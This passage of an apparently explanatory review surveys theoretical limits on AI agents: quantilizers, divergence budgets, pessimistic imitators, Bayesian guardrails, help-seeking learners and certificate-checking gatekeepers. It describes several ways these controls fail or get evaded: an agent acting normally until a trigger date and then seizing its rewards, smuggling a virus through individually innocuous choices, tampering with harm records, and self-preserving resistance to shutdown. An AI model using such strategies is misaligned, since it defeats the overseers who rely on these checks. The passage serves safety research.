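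This lower bound on the energy that information processing uses doesn't put an upper bound on χ, because it doesn't limit how much work an agent can cause with the information it processes. Choosing whether to open the dam involves only one bit. If the agent erased nothing else, its χ would be about 1.4 × 10¹² joules per nat, and a bigger dam would make it higher.

One of Fagan's simulations shows how little χ depends on what an agent does. A set of oscillators and a digital counter each had to identify the frequency of a signal, with accuracy used in place of work. Both were always right, but the counter kept clearing its memory, so the oscillators' χ was about a thousand times higher. If each device fired a weapon whenever it identified the same chosen frequency, the two weapons would fire on the same occasions.

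Fagan nevertheless draws conclusions about safety. An agent that damages its own memory must process more information to rebuild it, which lowers χ. Fagan infers that physics biases intelligent systems towards preserving themselves, even if nobody gives them a drive to survive. The calculation shows only that self-damage lowers χ. To argue that systems will tend to avoid self-damage, Fagan relies on a conjecture that systems driven by a steady supply of energy tend to develop structures that use it up faster. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not guarantee safety, because a self-preserving agent may resist being switched off.

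Fagan mainly recommends "symbiotic coupling" between people and AI systems, in which AI doesn't erode the internal structures, such as memories, that people rely on. The formal definition uses a second ratio, κ = W / R, where R is the information that a system processes while preserving it. Fagan calls κ "consciousness", but means only a physical quantity. A coupling is symbiotic if it lowers neither party's κ and eventually raises at least one. But R is in the denominator, so κ rises if a person preserves less information while causing the same amount of work. An AI system that eroded its users' memories could therefore satisfy the definition.

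Fagan also proposes caps on how fast an agent may cause work and process information. The theory doesn't derive these caps, so people would have to choose and enforce them. Unlike a cap on the energy an agent uses, a cap on W would cover a forest fire as well as the match that starts it. But enforcing it would require predicting both what an action will set off and what would have happened anyway. Energy is also a poor measure of harm, since poisoning a reservoir takes far less energy than draining it releases.

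The theory limits efficiency and energy use, but not harm. Fagan also argues that no agent can predict its own future perfectly, because its finite memory can't record the exact microscopic state of its hardware. That needn't prevent people from proving things about the agent. The thermostat's safety margin, for example, doesn't depend on tracking the thermostat's atoms.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) uses Landauer's limit to cap the complexity of a change in an agent's internal state, measured roughly as the length of the shortest program that describes the change. The abstract presents the cap as proved, but in the body of the paper it is a postulate. It doesn't follow from Landauer's limit, which applies to the number of bits erased. Wiping a one-terabyte disk erases 8 trillion bits, but a very short program can describe the change. The cap is also extremely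 loose. For a one-kilowatt agent at room temperature, it rises by about 40 billion times the disk's capacity for each second the change takes.

### How predictable an agent can be

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, set a limit on predictability instead. They use two standard quantities from information theory. The *entropy* H of a variable is the average uncertainty about it, in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The *mutual information* MI of two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let S be what an agent observes, A the action it takes and S′ the outcome. Their measure, *bi-predictability*, is

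P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

The numerator measures how much the observation and action together reveal about the outcome. The denominator is the total uncertainty in all three. For a system that takes no actions, A drops out of the formula. A coin lying on a table has P = 0.5 if nobody knows in advance which side is up, because its state now reveals its state later. A coin that someone tosses each time has P = 0.

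P can never exceed 0.5 in a classical (non-quantum) system. The numerator is at most H(S′), because the observation and action can't provide more information about the outcome than there is to know. It is also at most H(S) + H(A), because the observation and action can't provide more information than they contain. The denominator is the sum of these two limits, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum. For quantum systems the limit is 1, which a pair of fully entangled particles reaches.

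The paper also claims that the limit is lower for agents. It requires an agent to have a real choice of actions and to affect outcomes. Forward uncertainty, H(S′ | S, A), must also differ from backward uncertainty, H(S, A | S′). Forward uncertainty is how unsure an observer remains about the outcome after learning the observation and action, and backward uncertainty is how unsure the observer remains about the observation and action after learning the outcome. If the two differ, at least one is above zero, so P must be below 0.5.

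But P can be as close to 0.5 as one likes. Suppose an agent presses one of two keys at random and a screen shows its last ten key presses. The screen has 10 bits of entropy before and after the next press, and the press has one bit. The old screen and the press determine the new screen, so the mutual information is 10 bits and P is 10/21, or about 0.476. The agent meets all three conditions, the last because the new screen doesn't show which key press has just dropped off it. If the screen shows the last 100 presses, P is 100/201, or about 0.498. Hafez and colleagues accept that 0.5 remains the limit in principle and say only that agents fall short of it in practice.

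They tested the measure on three kinds of system. The first was a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another and the motion can be chaotic. In two batches of 300 simulations, P averaged 0.476 and 0.473, and forward and backward uncertainty were almost equal. Chaos didn't reduce P. The researchers sampled the pendulum's state 1,000 times a second, and even chaotic motion is easy to predict over such a short step.

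They then tested 21 reinforcement learning agents, which had learned by trial and error to make a simulated two-legged animal run, and found that P was about 0.33. The researchers disturbed the agents in eight ways, such as changing gravity or adding noise to what they observed. An alarm based on P and three related measures detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for an alarm based on the agents' rewards. Its median response time was 42 measurement periods, compared with 184 for the reward-based alarm. However, the four-measure alarm went off if any measure crossed its threshold, which also gave it more chances to raise a false alarm. The detection rates also exclude agents whose measurements were unstable before the disturbance.

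The language model tests used conversations between Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and each of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, totalling 4,574 turns. The researchers inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks, and their measures detected every one. They calculated P only from how often words and word fragments appeared. P correlated significantly with a standard measure of textual similarity in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another AI model's ratings of the conversation's quality in only 15. It therefore seems to track a conversation's coherence better than the quality of its content.

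The bound on P doesn't limit harm, because P depends only on the probabilities of outcomes and not on what they are. If a robot hands people either medicine or poison, swapping the two in every case would leave P unchanged. An alarm based on P may still help detect that something has changed, but it wouldn't detect an agent that had been poisoning people steadily from the start. If an open-ended agent's new behaviour keeps shifting the outcome probabilities, the alarm will either keep going off or need a new baseline each time. Hafez and colleagues propose a separate monitor that would detect changes in P and could then hold back the agent's actions or filter its inputs, but they tested only detection.

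### Momentum or fitness

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether rationality has simple laws. In September 2018, AI researcher Richard Ngo named one side of this dispute "realism about rationality", according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate. Realists, in Ngo's sense, think intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for it because it depends on an organism's entire body, genes and environment.

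In 2018 Ngo thought that intelligence was more like fitness. Human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitations of them that anyone has built. Fitness is hard to put into an equation, even though an animal can thrive in a new environment. So although people cope well with situations that evolution never prepared them for, there may not be anything simpler underlying their intelligence.

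The disagreement matters most when people extrapolate to agents much more intelligent than humans. Thinking of people as having consistent beliefs and goals is often useful. Ngo asked whether applying this picture to a superintelligent agent was like using Newton's physics where relativity is more accurate, which works well except in extreme cases, or like a caveman reasoning about outer space from everyday experience. A theorem about ideally rational agents would be a good guide to real ones only if the first comparison is right.

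The dispute often comes up in arguments about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has looked for mathematical foundations for reliable agents. One defender of that work agreed that rationality is more like fitness than momentum, but said this didn't much change the work's value because fitness is still a useful abstraction. A critic replied that the mathematics of fitness has had little effect on what people can build, whereas rockets depend on the theory of gravity and GPS on relativity. Others responded that the theory of natural selection, together with genetics, has probably greatly influenced medicine.

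For formal guarantees, the critic's argument is stronger. Natural selection explains much about living things, but it rarely lets biologists prove that a particular organism will never do something. The wiki page lists a more useful version of the question, which is whether a theory of rationality could be "sufficiently precise to build hierarchies of abstraction". With such a theory, people could derive one result from another many times over and still trust the conclusion. Engineers can do this with mechanics, and anyone who wants to prove limits on an agent needs to be able to do it too.

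Some evidence suggests that parts of the subject allow physics-like precision. In computational learning theory, researchers have already proved how much data a learner needs for certain tasks, and free-energy models of choice use a formula from thermodynamics to describe decisions. Another argument for simple laws is that agents correct themselves. An embryo or an ecosystem is fairly easy to disrupt, but an agent with a goal tends to return to pursuing it after a disturbance, so its end state may be easier to describe than its path there. A law that predicted this end state would be reassuring only if the agent's goal were good.

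A sceptic on LessWrong argues that because agents invent theories, a theory of everything agents do would have to keep expanding to include those theories. This difficulty applies especially to open-ended agents. The sceptic also suspects that no elegant and complete theory exists for agents with limited computing power, which includes every real agent.

The search for a general theory of agents is known as agent foundations. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) describes it as "not really math, not really science". A critic commenting on the post compared the field to string theory, arguing that it reasons about idealised superintelligences that nobody can test. A researcher in the field replied that the aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

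In the same discussion, Ngo reported a dramatic change of mind, to a view very close to the realism that the 2018 essay had criticised. Ngo now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* also describes the principles of agency as *scale-free*, meaning that the same principles apply to small and large agents, so evidence from economics and politics can help with AI alignment. If so, a single law could cover an AI system, a team of its copies and the company that runs them. But researchers would have to state that law as exactly as physicists state the conservation of energy before they could use it to prove a limit on what these agents will do.

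## The case for probabilistic bounds on decisions

A designer can limit how a particular agent makes its choices even without a law that applies to every agent. One approach is to limit how far the agent departs from a *base policy*, a known way of acting that people accept as safe enough, such as how a careful professional would do the job. This can bound harm that nobody has defined, if the base policy rarely causes it. Another approach is to judge each action by the worst account of its effects that the evidence still supports.

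### The cost of departing from a base policy

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) treats a decision as a change in the probability of each action a, from p₀(a) before the agent deliberates to p(a) afterwards. The paper assumes that the cost of narrowing down the options depends only on their probabilities, that reaching a less likely option costs more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. For example, narrowing eight equally likely options to one takes three halvings, so it must cost three times as much as one halving. Only a logarithm satisfies these assumptions, so singling out an option of probability p costs −(1/β) ln p, where 1/β converts information into utility.

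Averaged over the agent's choices, the cost of moving from p₀ to p is D(p‖p₀)/β, where

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)]

is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. An agent with utility function U then maximises its expected utility minus this cost:

F(p) = Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀).

To find the best p, define p*(a) = p₀(a)exp(βU(a))/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives U(a) = (1/β)[ln(p*(a)/p₀(a)) + ln Z]. Substituting this into F gives

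F(p) = (1/β)[ln Z − D(p‖p*)].

Only the divergence depends on p, and it is smallest when p = p*. The best policy therefore multiplies each base probability by exp(βU(a)) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Physicists use the same formula for a system at temperature T, where the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT). Utility takes the place of negative energy, and β takes the place of 1/kT. At very high temperature, with β near zero, the agent follows its base policy whatever the utilities. As the temperature falls, it concentrates on the actions with the highest utility, and at infinite β it always takes the best one.

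Physics doesn't supply a useful value of β, however. In Ortega and Braun's physical example, confining a single gas molecule to a fraction p of its box takes kT ln(1/p) of work. On this scale, singling out a one-in-a-million option at room temperature takes only about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Designers who want a restrained agent have to set a far larger penalty for singling out options.

β also has to be small enough for the range of the utilities. Suppose that the base policy does nothing 90% of the time, does something useful nearly 10% of the time and takes a disastrous action once in a million. A flawed utility function scores these at 0, 1 and 10. The agent then takes the disastrous action 1.8% of the time with β = 1 and 99.7% of the time with β = 2. The formula guarantees only that no probability grows by more than a factor of exp(β(U_max − U_min)), so calculating this bound requires knowing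 the range of the utility function.

Ortega and Braun also interpret β as the amount of searching an agent does. An agent that draws m options from its base policy and takes the best can't take an action it never drew, so it takes any given action with probability at most m times the base probability, whatever the utilities. Ortega and Braun prove that this sampling rule and the exponential formula become nearly identical as m and β grow together. This happens because both end up always choosing the best option, so we learn little from the theorem about moderate values of m and β.

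*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) extends the thermodynamic analogy to agents that repeatedly stake their resources on what will happen. Divergence between the truth and an agent's beliefs acts like waste heat, because it equals the growth the agent loses by being wrong. The extra growth an agent gets from perceiving the world can't exceed the mutual information between the world and what it perceives. For example, an agent that foresees fair coin tosses and bets at even odds can at best double its stake each time, but 40 doublings still multiply the stake by about a trillion. Qian acknowledges that the analogy breaks down because value, unlike entropy, is relative to a goal. The limit is the same whether the agent's goal is good or terrible.

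### Picking at random from the best one per cent

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed directly capping how much an action's probability can grow. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Taylor's *quantilizer* ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it acts as the base policy does in its best 1% of cases.

The proof of its guarantee is short. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Actions in the top fraction keep their relative frequencies, but their probabilities now have to add up to 1 instead of q, so each grows by a factor of 1/q. An action on the borderline grows by less, and the rest drop to zero. Therefore Q(a) ≤ p₀(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

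Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p₀(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm function c measures, which could be deaths, lost money or a kind of damage that nobody has thought of.

Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000 per decision. These risks can add up to 10% over 1,000 decisions and 100% over 10,000.

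Adding up the risks in this way assumes that the base policy would be equally safe in every situation the agent gets itself into, and that each disaster results from a single decision. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and the base policy picks each answer half the time. With q = 0.5, the agent can always give the answer it prefers, so it can spell out any 1,000-bit message. The base policy would produce that message with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The message could be a computer virus that another machine runs, even though no single choice was suspicious.

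Quantilizing whole runs avoids both assumptions. The base policy's risk over 1,000 decisions is about 0.1%, so an agent that picks from the best 1% of that policy's runs has a risk of at most 10%. That is the same bound as before, but this agent is much less capable, because it can do no better than a very good run of the base policy. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead assumes a form of independence between costs at different steps, but it provides an efficient algorithm for planning many steps ahead.

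For a given cap on how much any action's probability may grow, no rule achieves higher expected utility than a quantilizer, because expected utility is highest when the probabilities of the best actions are raised to the cap until all the probabilities add up to 1. *When to use quantilization*, another forum post, objects to the alternative of subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and taking whichever action scores highest, because such an agent tends to settle on one action, and if that action has a hidden flaw, the loss has no limit. The quantilizer's protection comes from choosing at random, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

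The guarantee relies entirely on the trusted distribution from which the quantilizer samples its actions, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but if people cause a certain disaster once in 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it as often as once in 10.

A quantilizer can also do harm when its base policy is harmless on average. Suppose that 1% of the base policy's actions do 100 units of hidden harm and another 1% do 100 units of hidden good. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could pick only from the harmful 1%, for an expected harm of 100 units. Taylor's bound still holds, because it ignores the good and limits the quantilizer to 100 times the base policy's expected harm of 1 unit. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019)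 proves that if people know only the average, and hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned rewards for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise them leaned forward and fell over. In another, an agent learned to trap a pinball between two bumpers indefinitely. Judged by what the designer actually wanted, the quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the trained agents only approximated true quantilizers.

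Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation as unlikely to be worthwhile, because they would weaken all of an agent's planning. It is more favourable to *myopic* training, which gives the agent no reward for results beyond a set time and so no incentive for elaborate long-term schemes. Myopic training may well be more practical, but it doesn't provide a bound like Taylor's.

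### When the limit applies only on average

Developers of language models commonly use a divergence limit. They first train a model to predict text, then train it to earn rewards while penalising its divergence from the original model. In experiments for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found that a fixed penalty no longer restrained the agent once it discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, much as the disastrous action came to dominate above when β rose to 2. So they gave their agents a fixed budget of divergence instead.

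A budget prevents this, but it limits only the average divergence, so an agent can spend all of it on one rare event. Raising an event's probability from r to x costs at least

x ln(x/r) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − r)].

When r is one in a million and x is 0.095, the first term is about 1.09 and the second is about −0.09, which add up to about one nat. A budget of one nat therefore allows the probability of a disaster to rise from one in a million to about 9.5%.

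A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can diverge from its base policy by up to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but it limits rare disasters far more tightly than a rule that only caps divergence at that level. The table gives the highest probability of disaster that each rule allows.

| Risk under the base policy | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 22% | 75% |
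| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 38% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 4.3% | 18% |

If a disaster becomes a million times less likely under the base policy, it also becomes a million times less likely under the quantilizer, but the risk under a divergence budget falls by only about half. An agent can make a one-in-a-million event certain with a divergence of 13.8 nats. A budget of 0.1 nats per word seems strict, but it reaches that total after 138 words. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence.

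Divergence does have the valuable property that if the base policy never takes an action, no agent with finite divergence from it takes that action either. This isn't true of *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 1% on that distance would let an agent take an action 1% of the time even if the base policy never takes it.

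### Staying close to an imitation

In practice, the base policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000. By the usual measure of training, this is an excellent imitation, because the divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly will take the action once in 1,000 times, so its divergence from the people is infinite even though its divergence from the imitator is zero.

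Cohen and colleagues prove that a clever agent can exploit this. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible program for predicting what people will do and gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ. For any simple event that has never happened, such as the date reaching 1 January 2030, each hypothesis about how people behave has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the event, then predicts that people will pursue the agent's goal almost as well as possible. This second hypothesis is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the goal and a search for a good plan. Until the event happens, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the second keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

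The agent can therefore behave normally until that date and then switch to a nearly optimal policy, for a total divergence of roughly Δ bits. This total doesn't depend on how long the agent continues after the switch or how well the people behaved. If the agent's goal is flawed, and the best way to achieve it is to seize control of its own rewards, only a fairly tight limit on divergence will prevent the agent from doing so. More data barely helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time. As the data grow, the complexity of the simplest event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

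Another experiment used a language model, Mixtral, as a teacher talking to a student that Mixtral also played. The teacher earned rewards when another program rated the student's replies as positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. When its divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats over the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came at the start, because the base model also predicted silence after that. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, comparing pairs of conversations, preferred the unmodified model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

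A policy that always did what the base model does once in 22,000 conversations would have a divergence of 10 nats from the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the base model. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the simplicity of the silent strategy didn't come from its being optimal, and the base model, Mixtral, is very different from an imitator that considers every program.

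Their remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the people gives it. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as one of the plausible hypotheses describes the people correctly, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. An agent within budget of the imitator is then also within budget of the people, and it never takes an action that they would never take.

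The agent should need less help over time. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that the cubed probabilities of asking for help at each step have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps. This would allow, for example, a probability of 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. But computing the pessimistic imitator exactly is infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues had no good approximation to test.

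### The most cautious plausible theory

Pessimism can also apply directly to the effects of actions. Ortega and Braun's formula already allows this. If β is negative and the formula applies to what the agent expects to observe, the agent's predictions shift towards bad outcomes, and in the limit it expects the worst. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, restrict this pessimism to theories that the evidence supports. They imagine a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world, one of which is correct. If the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the danger, whereas a majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member sees.

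In the mathematical version, a system starts with a probability for each theory and updates it as evidence arrives. Evidence may lower the true theory's probability, P, for a while, but large drops are unlikely. On average, 1/P doesn't rise, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, P never falls below δ times its initial value.

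The system keeps every theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is in the set, the highest estimate of harm from any theory in the set is at least as high as the true risk. A guardrail can then block any action for which this estimate exceeds a chosen threshold.

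Unlike the quantilizer's guarantee, this one doesn't weaken as decisions accumulate, but the total risk it permits still grows. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing disaster, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

One test of the method used a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had a list of ten features, and its average payout depended on how many matched a hidden list. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode, so the agent had to trade profit against safety. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as averaging the theories' estimates, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

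The guarantee applies only when α is small, which makes the guardrail more cautious. The hidden list has 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A realistic set of theories about the world would be vastly larger, and α would have to be correspondingly smaller. A guardrail can meet the guarantee and still be too cautious to be useful, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem.

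The method can handle an agent that might tamper with the records of harm. The theory that predicts actual harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm agree until the records are first wrong, so evidence can't favour either before then. With a small enough α, both probably stay in the set. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

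All of this assumes that a correct theory of the relevant part of the world is in the set from the start, and that people can put a lower bound on its initial probability. It also assumes that the system calculates the probabilities correctly. A practical system would use a neural network to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in those estimates.

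### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

An agent could instead learn what is safe from experience. Learning theorists usually express guarantees for such agents as bounds on regret, the agent's total shortfall in reward against the best policy. In a typical result, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If regret grows as the square root of the number of steps, the agent loses about 1,000 units of reward over a million steps, or 0.001 per step.

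*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why this fails if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose that action a earns one unit of reward per step, while action b leads to a *trap*, a state in which the agent earns nothing forever. In a second world, a and b swap roles. The agent doesn't know which world it is in when it chooses its first action. If it takes a with probability p, it loses on average a fraction 1 − p of all future reward in the first world and a fraction p in the second. One of these fractions is at least half, so no learning algorithm, however intelligent, can lose less than half in both worlds.

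Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that the agent periodically starts afresh. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current position. Under this measure, an agent in a trap incurs no further regret, because every action there is equally useless. Kosoy points out that algorithms of this kind, which explore at random, eventually enter every trap they encounter. That makes them unacceptable for tasks such as surgery, though not for video games.

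Kosoy's solution is an advisor who never enters a trap and who has at least a small chance of taking the best action. Before acting, the agent checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act and learns from what happens. For an agent that plans about H steps ahead, regret grows as H^¾ and the number of requests to the advisor as H^¼, so increasing H by a factor of 10,000 increases the requests only tenfold. The proof requires a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions.

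Access to an advisor doesn't by itself ensure that an agent avoids catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the advisor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, both the agent's regret and its rate of asking for help can approach zero.

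*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that have to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, in worlds with infinitely many states where mistakes can be irreversible. The agent may never see the same situation twice, so it relies on similar ones and asks for help when a situation is too unlike those it has seen. This works only if situations that the agent's measure of similarity rates as close call for similar actions. For example, two medical records may differ by a single word, such as "allergic", and require opposite treatments.

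Learning this way can also take extremely long. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, bringing the average regret down to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps when n is 1. When n is 10, it takes 10²² steps, or about 300,000 years at a billion steps a second. An average regret of 0.1 is still compatible with a 10% chance of losing everything at the start. The bound also measures regret against the advisor, so an agent that follows its advisor into a disaster incurs no regret.

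## The case for proofs relative to a model of the world

Keeping an agent close to a trusted policy can limit harm that nobody has foreseen. The alternative is to foresee the harm and prove that it won't happen, or is at least unlikely. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a specification, a verifier and a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier checks whether the agent meets the specification, assuming that the world behaves as the model describes.

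Without a world model, people can prove things only about an agent's inputs and outputs. For example, they could prove that a program never recommends more than a set dose of a drug. But whether that dose harms a patient depends on the patient's body, so proving the advice harmless also requires a model of the body.

The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution covers uncertainty that people can quantify, such as the roll of a die. The model returns a set of them to cover *Knightian* uncertainty, which people can't quantify, and the verifier has to allow for every distribution in the set. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a score from 0 to 1, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier calculates or estimates this score, and the system qualifies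 if the result is within a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour in the same way, by listing what each person might do without saying how likely it is. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but a long list leaves the agent little it can safely do. A self-driving car that allowed for any pedestrian leaping in front of it at any moment could never drive past one.

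Proponents of this approach argue that other industries became safer by understanding their systems instead of just testing them. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Proponents also point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world. A world model makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. It can also be much simpler than the agent, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

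Critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that models can be good enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, so are accurate world models. But a safety proof needs an accurate model of everything the plan might damage, not only of what the plan depends on. The agent's own model may also be encoded in a neural network in a form that nobody can inspect.

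### Grades of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if people managed to build it. The three scales are separate, so level 5 on one isn't equivalent to level 5 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
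| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test against existing scientific ones | Ordinary language, which an AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are easy to formalise | Tests that fill in templates at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formulas in which neural networks represent some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
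| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
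| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A single system can mix grades, using a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. But a high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade for another. For example, a level 10 proof based on a level 1 simulator shows only that no accident will happen in the simulator.

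The highest level of specification would require a complete account of human values, but many tasks need far less. A specification for a DNA synthesiser could list the pathogens that it must never make. For broader tasks, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a tentative definition of harm. An event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Whether an event counts as harm can therefore depend on the default. An agent that decides not to renew a donation harms the charity if the default is last year's donation, but not if the default is no donation.

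### From a proposed action to a certificate

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes how these components could work together in a "gatekeeper" that lets an agent operate only within agreed limits. It is the founding plan of a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. Under one of its sample specifications, there must be less than a one in 10,000 chance that anyone suffers harm they would have escaped if the AI system had done nothing.

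Suppose, for example, that an agent sells electricity from a battery that an island depends on. In the world model, the battery holds at most 19 units of charge. Each minute, the island's wind turbines raise the charge by one unit with a probability of at least two thirds. Otherwise, the charge falls by one. When the battery is full, any surplus is wasted, and when it is empty, the island has a blackout. The specification is that the risk of a blackout over the next day must be below 1%. Human experts have audited the model and the specification.

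The battery contains 18 units, and the agent proposes to sell 15 of them. A second AI system searches for a proof that the remaining three are enough. It doesn't find one, because the risk of a blackout could be about one in eight, so the gatekeeper blocks the sale. The agent then proposes to sell only eight units, and the second system produces a certificate showing that the risk is at most 0.24% if the agent sells nothing more that day. A small checking program confirms the certificate, and the sale goes ahead. As with proof-carrying code, people have to trust the checker, the model, the specification and the hardware that blocks unapproved sales, but not the agent or the system that found the proof.

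An action without a certificate may still be safe, since no verifier can recognise every safe action, but the gatekeeper needs an alternative to it. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so Dalrymple wants each system to have a backup policy that performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. On the island, the backup policy is to stop all sales. It has to take over early enough, because if only two units are left, stopping sales still leaves up to a one-in-four chance of a blackout. The gatekeeper therefore has to check, before approving any action, that the backup would still be safe afterwards.

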